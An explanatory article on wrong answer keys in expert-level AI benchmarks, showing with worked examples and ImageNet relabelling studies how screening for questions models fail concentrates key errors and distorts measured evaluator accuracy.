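# Wrong answer keys in the hardest expert-level questions, and what they do to measured evaluator accuracy

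## Answer keys, difficulty and the testing of evaluators

An answer key is the set of official answers used to mark a test, and each of those answers is "the key" to its question. AI developers rely heavily on answer keys to measure what a model can do. They give the model a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and publish the percentage of its answers that match the key. By early 2025 the older benchmarks had become too easy. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) noted that leading models scored above 90% on popular ones, which made it hard to tell a good model from a better one. Several groups therefore recruited experts to write questions at the edge of what specialists know. Audits in 2025 and 2026 then found that a large share of the official answers in some of these very hard sets were wrong or indefensible.

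Wrong answer keys make it harder to measure how well a model answers questions. They also matter for a less familiar use of answer keys, which is to test evaluators. An evaluator is a person or AI system that judges whether answers are right, such as a teacher or a language model that grades the output of other models.

### Testing an evaluator

To test an evaluator, the tester starts with a known-answer set, a collection of questions with official answers. For each question, the tester shows the evaluator a proposed answer but not the official one, and records whether the evaluator judges the proposed answer right or wrong. The official answer determines which verdict counts as correct. The evaluator's measured accuracy is the fraction of its verdicts that are correct by this standard.

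The result is the evaluator's *measured accuracy*, or how often it agrees with the answer key. The tester wants to know its *true accuracy*, or how often it is right. The two are equal if every key is right.

Suppose one key is wrong. The question is how many prime numbers lie between 20 and 30. The right answer is 2 (23 and 29), but the author also counted 27, so the key is 3. A good evaluator who sees the proposed answer "2" will accept it and lose a point. Shown "3", the same evaluator will reject it and lose a point again. (Shown "5", the evaluator rejects it and agrees with the key, so a wrong key does no harm there.)

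Suppose a test has 100 questions with one proposed answer each, and wrong keys reverse the expected verdict on ten of them. An evaluator who never errs gets a measured accuracy of 90%. An evaluator whose only mistakes are the same ten errors found in the key has a true accuracy of 90% but a measured accuracy of 100%, so the test ranks the worse evaluator higher. Measured and true accuracy can still match, but only if the errors happen to cancel.

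Researchers often use human judgments as the standard for testing evaluators. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the usual protocol for AI judges, in which the judge receives a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer (the answer key), and researchers compare its verdicts with those of people. In a typical case from *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents over long tasks, at least two people labelled each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, and a third settled any disputes. The AI judge matched their labels on 278 of the 300 answers, and *AMA-Bench* reports this 92.67% agreement as the judge's accuracy.

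But the human labellers could see the reference answer. Where that answer was wrong, both they and a judge using the same reference would tend to mark right answers as wrong, and so would agree. The 92.67% is therefore decent evidence that the judge grades the way people do when both have the same key, but it is evidence of true accuracy only to the extent that the key is right.

### Four defects

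Measured accuracy can come apart from true accuracy because of four different defects. Here is an invented example of each:

- A wrong answer to a sound question: the prime numbers above, with 3 as the key.
- A question with a missing assumption: "At what temperature does water boil?", with 100 °C as the key. That holds at sea level, which the author forgot to specify. On a high mountain the temperature is lower.
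- A question with several valid answers: "Which number gives 49 when squared?", with 7 as the key. The author left nothing out, but −7 is just as good.
- A right answer that the scoring code rejects: the key is 0.5, a student writes 1/2, and a program that compares the two character by character marks the student wrong.

A question has a *key error* if its official answer is wrong or if, as written, it has no single defensible answer. The prime, water and square examples all have key errors. The example of the student who wrote 1/2 does not, because the key is right and the error is in the program. The *key error rate* is the share of questions in a set, or in one difficulty band of it, that have a key error.

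All four defects appear in published question sets. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, reviewed samples from fifteen older benchmarks. One school arithmetic problem described a person with 14 bags of cookies, 28 cookies in all, and asked for the number of bags. The key was 2, the number of cookies in each bag. They also found problems with up to 30% of the reading-comprehension questions they sampled, largely because the questions were so open that nobody could list every acceptable answer.

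Missing assumptions can be much harder to spot. One problem in CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, asked for the lowest energy of a small lattice of interacting quantum spins. Physicists write such interactions in two conventions, and the operators in one are half the size of those in the other. Each interaction multiplies two operators, so the energies differ by a factor of four, and the problem's author had not specified which convention to use. Ansari, Sun and colleagues audited six physics benchmarks with a team of physicists for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). They repaired this problem by writing out the formula in full.

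The same team found a clear case of a correct answer being marked wrong in PHYBench, another physics set. The task was to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P with a fourth on top. The model under test gave P/(3√6), and the key was (√6/18)P. The two are equal, but the scoring program gave the model's answer zero. The physicists reviewed 56 PHYBench questions on which the program had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol as wrong. They blamed the scoring for 40 of them, the question or its key for 13, and the model for three.

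Questions with a missing assumption overlap with questions that have several valid answers. The spin problem, for example, has two valid answers because its author left out a convention. The distinction matters little, since in both cases someone has to rewrite the question or drop it, whereas a sound question with a wrong answer needs only a new key.

The distinction between key errors and scoring faults matters much more, because published error rates often include both. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) had people inspect the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and counted about 30 as invalid. By their breakdown, roughly 28 were scoring faults, one was an ambiguous question and one had a wrong key. Elsewhere in GSM8K, they found the grader marking $7.00 wrong and $7 right. Reporting "30% invalid"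 would be accurate, but would lead most readers to greatly overestimate the key error rate, which was about 2%.

### Three expert-level question sets

Much of the evidence about very hard questions comes from three sets.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from questions contributed by nearly 1,000 subject experts. Phan and colleagues report that the exam has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest have a short exact answer.

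David Rein and seven colleagues built GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"). The *GPQA* entry in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, lists 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, and most published scores are for a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the current version, which has 338 problems, all but twelve of them private. Each answer is a Python object, often a whole number, that a program can compare with the key.

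### Two meanings of "hard"

*Rated difficulty* is how hard the author or a reviewer says a question is. The tiers in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* are ratings of this kind. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

*Observed difficulty* is how often people or models fail to give the official answer. It depends on who takes the test, so a question that is very hard for a chemist from another subfield can be routine for a 2026 model. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, PhD-level experts scored 65% on GPQA and skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with access to the web. The same source lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the Diamond subset.

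Observed difficulty also depends on the answer key. Any reviewer would rate the earlier question about how many primes lie between 20 and 30 as easy. But if the key is wrongly set to 3, everyone who counts the primes correctly is marked wrong, and the question's failure rate places it among the hardest in the set.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a small study of how language models handle statistics, checked some of its answer keys before analysing the results. It compared every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key with the original exam. In a high-school exam with 25 such questions, two had wrong keys. One of these asked for descriptions to be matched to types of sampling, and its key had swapped two of the types. The other near-zero questions in the study had sound keys, but some were difficult and others relied on an image or an earlier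 question that the models could not see. A very high failure rate is therefore a reason to check the key, but does not by itself show that the key is wrong.

When all capable test-takers miss a question, that is a better reason to suspect the answer key in an easy exam than in a hard one. The result is odd for a high-school question, so somebody checks it. Humanity's Last Exam was designed to produce that result, and it sent a question to human review only after several leading models had failed it (or, for multiple choice, had done worse on average than random guessing). In such a set, a question with a wrong key has the same failure rate as a good question, so the failure rate alone can't distinguish them.

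### Why expert-level keys are hard to check

Anyone who doubts the key to an arithmetic problem can rework it in a minute, but almost nobody can do that with an expert-level question. In announcing *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) quoted two Fields Medalists who had looked at some of its research-level problems. Terence Tao thought that, short of a real expert in the area, the way to solve them in the near term was a graduate student in a related field with AI and a lot of algebra software. Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw, none of which were really in his area. If a mathematician of that rank can't readily solve a problem outside his own field, very few people besides its author may be able to check its key. Ansari and colleagues met the same shortage in physics. Even with faculty members and graduate researchers to draw on, they audited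 only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems because they lacked people in the remaining subfields.

Checking the keys also takes a lot of time. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest ones take days. If the average is ten hours, which is only a guess, one fresh solution for each of the 338 problems would take 3,380 hours, or more than a year and a half for one person working full time. That covers a single check of each key and no time for settling disagreements.

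All this would matter less if every answer could be tested independently. Some can be. If the answer is a factor of a large number, one division confirms it, however long the factor took to find. But the answer to many expert-level questions is a count, a constant or an energy, and the only real check is to derive it again by another route. FrontierMath describes its answers as automatically verifiable, meaning that a program can check whether a submitted answer matches the known solution. The program does not check whether the known solution is right.

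(FrontierMath does have one feature that helps. Its builders chose answers that a person has less than a 1% chance of guessing, so when two people work separately and arrive at the same large number, that is strong evidence for it, unless they made the same mistake. On a question with four options, two people who guess blindly will agree a quarter of the time.)

The natural way to check a factual answer is to look it up. The rules of Humanity's Last Exam deliberately made this difficult by requiring questions that resisted a simple internet search and allowing contributors to draw on unpublished research. One published sample is about how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The search rule makes sense for a test of knowledge, since a model could otherwise look up the answers, but it also deprives reviewers of the easiest way to catch a wrong key. Reviewers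 did have a detailed solution from each contributor, but reading a solution is a weaker check than producing one, because a reader can follow the author's reasoning without noticing a mistake.

AI systems can now do part of this work, and Epoch AI used them in its 2026 review of FrontierMath. They ease the shortage of time and people, but they don't provide a fully independent test, since a model can make the same mistake as the question's author.

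These considerations give reason to suspect the answer keys of the hardest questions, but they do not show that the keys are wrong. Specialists write such questions about their own subject, and they may well take more care than someone writing a school quiz. Are key errors more common in the hardest questions? If so, what can anyone conclude about an evaluator who agrees with the key on, say, 85% of them?

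## Two reasons to expect more wrong keys among hard questions

There are two reasons to expect more key errors among the hardest questions. First, question writers probably make more mistakes on hard material, and reviewers catch fewer of them. Second, many builders keep only the questions that AI models get wrong, and a model also appears to get a question wrong when its answer is right but the key is wrong.

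### Production

Let w be the share of submitted questions that have a key error, and r the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Assume that reviewers discard every question in which they catch an error, and never discard a sound one. Out of N submissions, Nw have a key error and Nw(1−r) of those get through. All N(1−w) sound questions get through too. The key error rate of the released set is therefore

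w(1−r) / [w(1−r) + (1−w)] = w(1−r) / (1−wr).

Suppose authors write wrong keys for w = 10% of 1,000 easy questions, and reviewers catch r = 80% of those errors. Reviewers remove 80 of the 100 questions with wrong keys, which leaves 20 among the 920 released, or about 2%. For 1,000 hard questions with w = 30% and r = 30%, reviewers remove 90 of the 300 with wrong keys, which leaves 210 among the 910 released, or about 23%.

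In this example, writers err three times as often on hard questions as on easy ones, but the released error rate is more than ten times as high because the two changes multiply. Before review, the ratio of bad questions to sound ones is w/(1−w), and review multiplies that ratio by (1−r). Moving from easy to hard questions multiplies w/(1−w) by 3.9 and (1−r) by 3.5. Either change alone would raise the released rate much less, to 8% with w = 30% and r still at 80%, or to 7% with w = 10% and r = 30%.

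These inputs are illustrative, so the 2% and 23% are not estimates for any real set. The argument depends on whether w rises and r falls as difficulty increases.

The case for a rising w is plausible but not conclusive. Hard questions tend to need longer derivations, which give the author more chances to slip. If the chance of a slip is 1% at each step, slips are independent and the author never rechecks the work, the chance of at least one slip is about 10% in ten steps and 30% in thirty-five. Experts do submit faulty questions. *Soohak* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark with a research-level part called Challenge and an easier part called Mini. Son, Kim and colleagues rejected so many submissions for contradictions, missing assumptions or lack of a unique answer that they could build a separate 99-question test from them, in which a model scores only by pointing out the flaw.

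But harder questions also get more care. Contributors told Son and colleagues that a Challenge problem often took a day or more to write, while Mini questions took much less time. Five students submitted 434 questions, mostly for Mini. A professor who spends two days on one problem may well make fewer errors per question than a student who writes dozens.

The case for a falling r is stronger, because the builders' own review rules support it. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes, and their instructions estimated three to five minutes for a whole review. A reviewer could mark a question "unsure", but the ordinary scores mostly reflected how advanced and well designed it was. Five minutes is enough to work out the answer to an easy question, so the reviewer will catch most wrong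 keys, but it is hardly enough to test the key to a question that takes a specialist hours. The rule therefore makes r high for easy questions and low for hard ones, even if every reviewer is conscientious.

Son and colleagues also found independent solutions often prohibitively hard to get, especially for Challenge, so they did not obtain them for the whole collection. Instead, an outside organisation examined a random sample and flagged about 5% of it. Son and colleagues treat 5% as an upper bound on the error rate because some of the flags came from misunderstandings by the evaluators. That holds only if the evaluators missed few errors, which is doubtful for questions this hard. The 5% is also an average over the whole collection, which has 702 questions in Mini and 340 in Challenge. Error rates of 1% in Mini and 13% in Challenge would also average about 5%.

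Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, expect the problem to get worse. They describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer reliably write questions at the frontier, verify the reference answers, or tell a truly hard question from an ill-posed one. In the formula, r would then approach zero and the released error rate would approach w. They base this on the history of mathematics benchmarks, each generation of which has needed more expertise to write and more effort to verify, but they do not measure w or r.

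### What contributors are paid for

Incentives can lead question writers to produce more wrong keys. Phan and colleagues offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question. But according to the paper's appendix, all the models first had to get a short-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. The main text gives a slightly different rule, based on random guessing.

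Son and colleagues paid between $36 and $3,623 per question, depending on which part of the collection it entered. Small or mid-sized models had to fail a question for it to enter Mini, and every large open model on their panel had to fail it for it to enter Challenge. The five highest earners, mostly faculty members who wrote for Challenge, received $68,000 between them.

This can raise the error rate without any dishonesty. Normally, a strong model's disagreement gives an author good reason to recheck the answer. Under these rules, the author hopes the model will disagree. An honest author will rework the questions that the models "solve" and leave alone the ones they "fail", including any with a wrong key. Authors can also revise a question until the models fail it, which may happen because a revision accidentally introduced a mistake or an ambiguity. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000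 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed.

Payment also affects what people choose to write. Son and colleagues report an "incentive misalignment" in which contributors saw questions built from niche research papers as a more reliable route to higher pay than original contest-style problems. Their point was not about wrong keys, but very few people can review a question that combines several specialised papers, so the shift towards such questions probably lowers r.

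There is some evidence on the other side. *COMPOSITE-Stem* (2026), another expert-written science benchmark, reports no sign of misaligned incentives among its contributors, who seemed mostly curious about how well AI understands their fields. This is a reason to doubt that experts knowingly submit bad questions for money, but it is much weaker evidence against honest mistakes that nobody rechecked. The paper also acknowledges that the benchmark had no full external audit.

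Builders can also change the incentives. When the models' answers disagreed with a key, Son and colleagues asked the question's author to solve it again later. Two reviewers also read the models' solutions and queried any key that a convincing solution contradicted. This process led to 87 corrected submissions. After the release of Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety offered bounties for reports of major errors.

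### Selection

A *failure screen* is a rule that keeps a question only if chosen models fail to give its official answer. Builders use one to make a question set hard, but it also changes the key error rate, even if authors and reviewers are as good on hard questions as on easy ones.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the models never match a wrong key. All 50 then pass the screen. If the models solve 90% of the 950 sound questions, the other 95 also pass, and 50 of the 145 questions that pass (34%) have wrong keys. If the models solve 98%, only 19 sound questions pass, and 50 of the 69 questions that pass (72%) have wrong keys.

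| Sound questions that models solve | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Key error rate among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 100% |

So a failure screen gets worse as the models get better, and with a perfect model it would keep only questions with wrong keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares strict screens to error detectors whose output the builder keeps instead of throwing away.

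Guo calls the rise in the error rate *error enrichment* and gives the general formula θ = πc/f, where π is the error rate before the screen, c is the share of faulty questions that survive it, f is the share of all questions that survive it, and θ is the error rate among the survivors. In the 90% row, π = 5%, c = 1 and f = 14.5%, so θ = 34%. The error rate rises whenever the screen removes a larger share of the sound questions than of the faulty ones.

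The screen adds no wrong keys, so their number stays at 50 in every row. But builders usually want a fixed number of questions. To end up with 1,000, a builder whose models solve 90% of sound questions needs about 6,900 submissions, and the finished set will contain about 345 wrong keys. With models that solve 98%, the builder needs about 14,500 submissions and ends up with about 725 wrong keys.

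For Humanity's Last Exam, 13,000 of 70,000 attempts survived the screen, so f is about 19%. If no model matched a wrong key, each percentage point of wrong keys among the attempts would have become about 5.4 points among the questions sent to reviewers. This is a rough guide because some attempts may have been versions of the same question. The screen used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1. Today's models would solve many more of the sound questions, so the same screen would now raise the share of wrong keys more.

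Researchers worried about this kind of selection well before the current expert-level sets. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting examples that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, and that builders should validate test labels thoroughly. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used language models of varying strength to filter easy examples out of existing sets. The stronger the model, the less human annotators had agreed about the examples that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Guo, who had better information about the true labels, found wrong labels on 61% of the images that 66 classifiers all missed,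 compared with 11% of images overall.

Suggestive evidence also comes from physics. To save their experts' time, Ansari and colleagues audited four of their six benchmarks only where the grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol wrong, which is a failure screen applied after the fact. In UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, they attributed 18 of the 22 failures to a faulty question or key, three to the scoring and one to the model. Those 18 made up 82% of the failures but only 18% of the 100 questions sampled, though the true share in the sample could be higher because nobody checked the other 78. Across all three sets drawn from public exercises and exams, the model was at fault in only four of 152 failures, although scoring faults were the main cause in the other two sets.

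These results fit the last rows of the table, where a very good model gets few sound questions wrong. They don't show that enrichment grew as models improved, because Ansari and colleagues did not audit a weaker model's failures for comparison.

### What would weaken selection

The examples assume that models never match a wrong key, but in multiple choice they sometimes will by luck. Suppose the models still solve 90% of sound questions, lucky guesses included, but also pick the official answer on a quarter of the questions with wrong keys. The screen then removes about 12 of the 50 wrong keys, and the share of wrong keys among the remaining questions falls from 34% to 28%. This effect shrinks as models improve, because a model that can work out the right answer will choose it and so won't match the wrong key. The exception is a question whose options don't include the right answer, where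 even the best model has to pick a wrong option and may still match the key.

Models may also match a wrong key because they make the same mistake as the question's author. The screen counts such a *shared error* as a correct answer and removes the question. The wrong keys that remain after a strict screen are therefore mostly ones that models do not reproduce.

Builders can also change the screen itself. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of hard mathematics questions, could submit a question if at most three of five models solved it. This lets many more sound questions through, so wrong keys make up a smaller share of the set, but it does not remove them, since a question still qualifies when no model's answer matches the key. Requiring at least one model to match the key is more effective. Son and colleagues bought 112 of their Challenge problems from ScienceBench, a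 platform for advanced mathematics questions, and at least one model had solved each of them. In the worked example, that requirement would eliminate all 50 wrong keys. However, it would also eliminate every sound question that no model can solve, and builders of very hard sets want those questions most.

The other remedy is for people to check the questions that survive screening. Suppose 50 wrong keys survive alongside 95 sound questions, an error rate of 34%. By the production formula, reviewers who catch 80% of the wrong keys cut that rate to 10%, while reviewers who catch 30% cut it only to 27%. With the stronger models, even reviewers who catch 80% leave ten wrong keys among 29 questions, which is 34% again, so a better screening model can cancel out the benefit of good review.

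### How to tell the two apart

If authors make more mistakes when writing harder questions, key errors should rise with rated difficulty, even in a set that nobody has screened. If screening favors questions with wrong keys, errors should rise with how often the screening models miss a question, even if authors err equally often on easy and hard questions.

A fair test of whether writers produce more wrong keys on harder questions would have experts check random samples from each band of rated difficulty in an unscreened set. Observed difficulty can't replace the rating, because a wrong key by itself makes a question look hard. In the 1,000-question example, 34% of the questions that the weaker models fail have wrong keys, and none of the questions they solve do, even if the writers err at the same rate on every kind of question.

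A researcher could test selection by screening one pool of questions with weaker and stronger models and comparing how often the remaining questions have wrong keys. The comparison should hold rated difficulty fixed. Otherwise the stronger models may leave harder questions, and production alone could explain a higher rate of wrong keys.

When both mechanisms operate, they can produce a surprising pattern. Suppose the easy and hard bands from the production example, with 1,000 submissions each, go through a failure screen before the human review. Suppose also that the models solve 98% of the sound easy questions and half of the sound hard ones, and never match a wrong key.

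- In the easy band, 18 sound questions and 100 wrong keys reach the reviewers. They catch 80 of the wrong keys, so 20 of the 38 released questions (53%) have key errors.
- In the hard band, 350 sound questions and 300 wrong keys reach the reviewers. They catch 90, so 210 of the 560 released questions (38%) have key errors.

Without the screen the rates were 2% and 23%, so the screen has reversed the order. The models solve almost every sound easy question, and an "easy" question that they all fail is therefore very suspicious. (The statistics exams in *Beyond Accuracy* happen to fit: both wrong keys were in the high-school exam, and the same check found none in a doctoral one. But the doctoral exam had only eight multiple-choice questions, far too few to show a trend.)

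An audit showing that errors in a screened set do not rise with rated difficulty is therefore weak evidence against production. For the same reason, someone with limited time to check such a set should start with the questions an expert would expect the models to solve, rather than those that look most advanced.

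## Controlled tests of keeping what models get wrong

The worked example of 1,000 questions used assumed numbers. To measure the actual effect of a failure screen, a researcher needs a large set of questions whose wrong keys are known. The researcher can then run any screen on the set and count the wrong keys that get through. Expert-level sets are too hard to check for this purpose, but an old set of photographs works well.

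### A set with known errors

ImageNet's validation set contains 50,000 photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 classes such as "pier" or "barbershop". Programs that classify images are scored on how often they give the official label, so the labels serve as an answer key. The labels date from 2012, and many are wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) blame much of this on minimally trained crowd workers, and note that a label typically came from the search query that found the picture.

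Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to re-examine every photograph and draw a box around each ImageNet object that a viewer would notice at once. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. One "pier" was a suspension bridge, and one "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, which looks almost the same to a non-expert. The team settled the snake's identity by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

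Guo used this relabelling as the main standard and an earlier one, ReaL, as a cross-check. A label counts as wrong if none of the boxed objects belongs to its class. If a picture shows a desk, a mouse and a keyboard, any of the three is a correct label. Excluding the 2% of pictures the annotators were unsure about, 11.1% of the labels are wrong.

Guo then ran 103 public classifiers on the pictures, and combined 66 of them, all trained with ImageNet labels, into 482 different screens. Five rows give the picture:

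| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11% |
| Those that one common classifier, ResNet-50, misses | 23.5% | 28% |
| Those that at least 40 of 66 classifiers miss | 14.6% | 38% |
| Those that at least 50 of 66 miss | 11.5% | 42% |
| Those that all 66 miss | 3.8% | 61% |

The last row contains 1,892 images, of which 1,833 have a clear verdict.

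The error rate rose from 11.1% before the screen to 61% among the surviving images because wrongly labelled images were about 13 times as likely to survive as correctly labelled ones. In the formula θ = πc/f, π is the error rate before the screen (11.1%), f is the share of all images that survived (3.75%) and θ is the error rate among the survivors (61%), so c, the share of wrongly labelled images that survived, must be about 21%. That is roughly 1,120 of the 5,410 wrongly labelled images, compared with 715 of the 43,500 correctly labelled ones, or 1.6%.

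The screen removed four-fifths of the wrong labels, whereas the worked example assumed that it would keep all of them. Each wrong label it removed matched the answer of at least one of the 66 classifiers. With that many classifiers, some of these matches are luck, but shared error probably matters too. Volkov and colleagues found that corrected labels raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points for models trained with ImageNet labels and by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models, which suggests that the first group had learned to reproduce some of ImageNet's mistakes. The error rate among the remaining images still reached 61%, because the screen also removed more than 98% of the correctly labelled images.

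For 71% of the survivors, at least one classifier named something that really is in the picture, so most were not hard pictures that also happened to have bad labels. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model could recognise, which is what a builder wants from such a screen. Guo also ranked all the images by how little confidence the classifiers had in the official label, a standard way to hunt for label errors. Of the same number of images picked by that ranking, 58% had wrong labels, slightly fewer than among the survivors.

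Nobody changed a label between the first row of the table and the last. Selection alone is therefore enough to turn a set with 11% wrong labels into one with 61%, with no need for careless authors or perverse payments. (The 2012 workers may well have erred more often on hard pictures, such as the vipers, and classifiers would miss some of those under any label. The 71% figure suggests that this is the smaller part of the effect.)

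The exact figure of 61% is less certain. Volkov and colleagues' annotators marked only what stood out, and they saw suggestions from models while they worked. They could have missed a small or camouflaged object that the original label named correctly, and this is most likely in images that every classifier gets wrong. ReaL has a related weakness, since its raters judged classes that models had proposed. It gives higher rates of wrong labels, 15.7% overall and 69% among the survivors. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, but both find a much higher rate of wrong labels among the survivors than overall.

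### How the error rate grows

The error rate rises fairly regularly as a builder tightens the screen by adding models. Each time the extra models halve the number of surviving images, they remove only about a third of the surviving wrong labels, so the error rate grows by a factor of 0.67/0.5, or 1.34. If the builder instead requires one model to fail on more random crops of each image, the factor is 1.49 per halving. The last row of the table is about 2.6 halvings from the ResNet-50 row, and 28% × 1.34^2.6 is 60%, close to what Guo measured.

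To check whether the curve applied beyond the 66 models it was fitted to, Guo fixed the tests in advance and then used the curve to predict 394 screens made from two other kinds of classifier: 22 that match pictures to text, and 14 that had trained on much larger collections before learning ImageNet's classes. The predictions were off by 2.4 percentage points on average for each group. The better of two simple guesses (that a screen changes nothing, or that every wrong label survives) was off by 29 points for the first group and 39 for the second. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on a particular type of model, but the photographs were the same throughout.

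The curve predicted less accurately on new photographs, and it predicted too few errors for the strictest screens. All 66 classifiers missed the same 726 pictures in ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 that other researchers collected using ImageNet's original procedure. The curve predicted that 46% of those 726 had wrong labels, but a separate human relabelling found that 67% did. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the curve's predictions were off by an average of 10.1 points. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, but the strictest screens built from one group of classifiers left between 13 and 36 pictures, about half of them mislabelled. These classifiers rarely miss a correctly labelled picture, so few such pictures remain after screening.

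Guo's data also include a comparison between weak and strong models, which the physics audits lacked. Of the mistakes made by AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, 18% were on images with wrong labels, compared with 42% for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. Guo points out that this is largely the same result as the curve, because a more accurate model by definition makes fewer mistakes.

One kind of screen left far fewer wrong labels than predicted. ImageNet-A, a well-known set of hard pictures, uses only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its screening models could choose only among those 200. Guo applied a version of that rule to ImageNet's own photographs of the 200 classes, and 2.3% survived. At that survival rate, the curve predicts that 60% of the labels will be wrong, but the measured rate was 24%. When the model could choose among all 1,000 classes, 6.9% of the photographs survived,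 and 28% of those had wrong labels. Limiting the choices to 200 classes therefore removed two-thirds of the survivors but hardly changed the error rate.

This is probably because a short list prevents confusion with the 800 missing classes, and such confusion seems about as common on correctly labelled pictures as on wrongly labelled ones. Multiple-choice questions also limit a model's possible answers, so a low survival rate in a multiple-choice set is probably a poor guide to the set's error rate too.

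### What people do after the screen

The finished ImageNet-A has another surprise, which is that it shows no measurable enrichment at all. A volunteer who saw the labels but no model output went through 200 of its images for Guo. Of the 140 that the volunteer could decide, 10% had a wrong label, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%. That is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole, and the interval also includes the 6.5% for the same 200 classes. The evidence is thin, because the volunteer marked the other 60 images as unclear, and counting those all one way or the other gives anything from 7% to 37%. (Two AI judges were no help. They flagged only one of the 14 labels that the volunteer called wrong.)

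If the screen alone raises the error rate from 6.5% to 24%, something must have lowered it again, and the obvious candidate is the human selection that followed. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe the steps for one class. They downloaded 81,413 dragonfly pictures, and two ResNet-50 models failed on 8,925 of them. A second filter, for variety, left 1,452. Over several months, graduate students who had memorised the classes picked 80 of these, choosing clear pictures that showed only one class. They had also dropped classes that tend to overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee". Careful picking is a plausible but unproven explanation, because the pictures came from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and nobody knows how many started with a wrong label.

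*ImageNet-Hard* also had human review, but the result was much worse. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built it from pictures in several existing sets, keeping those that OpenAI's CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. According to Guo, they then removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the rest still had label problems. About half of the finished set comes from ImageNet, so Guo could check that half against the relabelling. Of 5,464 images with a clear verdict, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers.

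The difference may come from what the reviewers had to do. ImageNet-A included a picture only if a reviewer chose it, so doubtful ones were left out, whereas ImageNet-Hard kept a picture unless a reviewer objected. The first method is much safer, but it needs reviewers who can tell at a glance that a label is right. Reviewers of expert-level questions can seldom do that, so they work more like the reviewers of ImageNet-Hard.

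The bad labels in ImageNet-Hard distorted scores in both directions. About half of the best model's errors on the ImageNet half were on pictures with no correct accepted answer. Guo rescored the model on the pictures that contain an ImageNet object, accepting only objects that are really there, and its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model had lost credit on pictures with bad labels, but it had also earned credit elsewhere by naming things that were not in the picture.

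Screening for items that models get wrong can still produce a good hard set if someone verifies the items kept. In ImageNet, 5,735 photographs were each misclassified by at least 50 of the 66 classifiers. Of these, 444 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object according to both relabellings. The 36 classifiers not used in the screen averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 photographs and 44% on the verified 444. The verified photographs are still hard, but they make up only about one in thirteen of those the screen kept.

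### From pictures to questions

The formula is simple counting, so it applies to physics problems as well as to photographs, but the values of c and f do not carry over. A slip in a long derivation can produce a strange number that no model would match, which pushes c towards 100%, while errors that models share with the key lower it. Models also fail many sound expert-level questions, which raises f. Guo's study cannot show the net effect of these differences. A companion manuscript on the answer keys of text benchmarks was still in preparation in November 2026.

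Guo also tested one question set, VQA v2, which consists of short questions about photographs. Ten people answered each question, and the official answer is the most common one. Guo called it disputed if fewer than half of the ten had given it. For example, the official answer to "What is this man doing?" is "dissecting worm", which two people gave. The official answer was disputed for 19% of a sample of 50,000 questions, but for 66% of the questions that all six models failed. The ImageNet curve predicted the results of the VQA screens to within 1.6 points on average. A disputed answer need not be wrong, so this shows only that screens collect contentious questions, not that they collect wrong answers.

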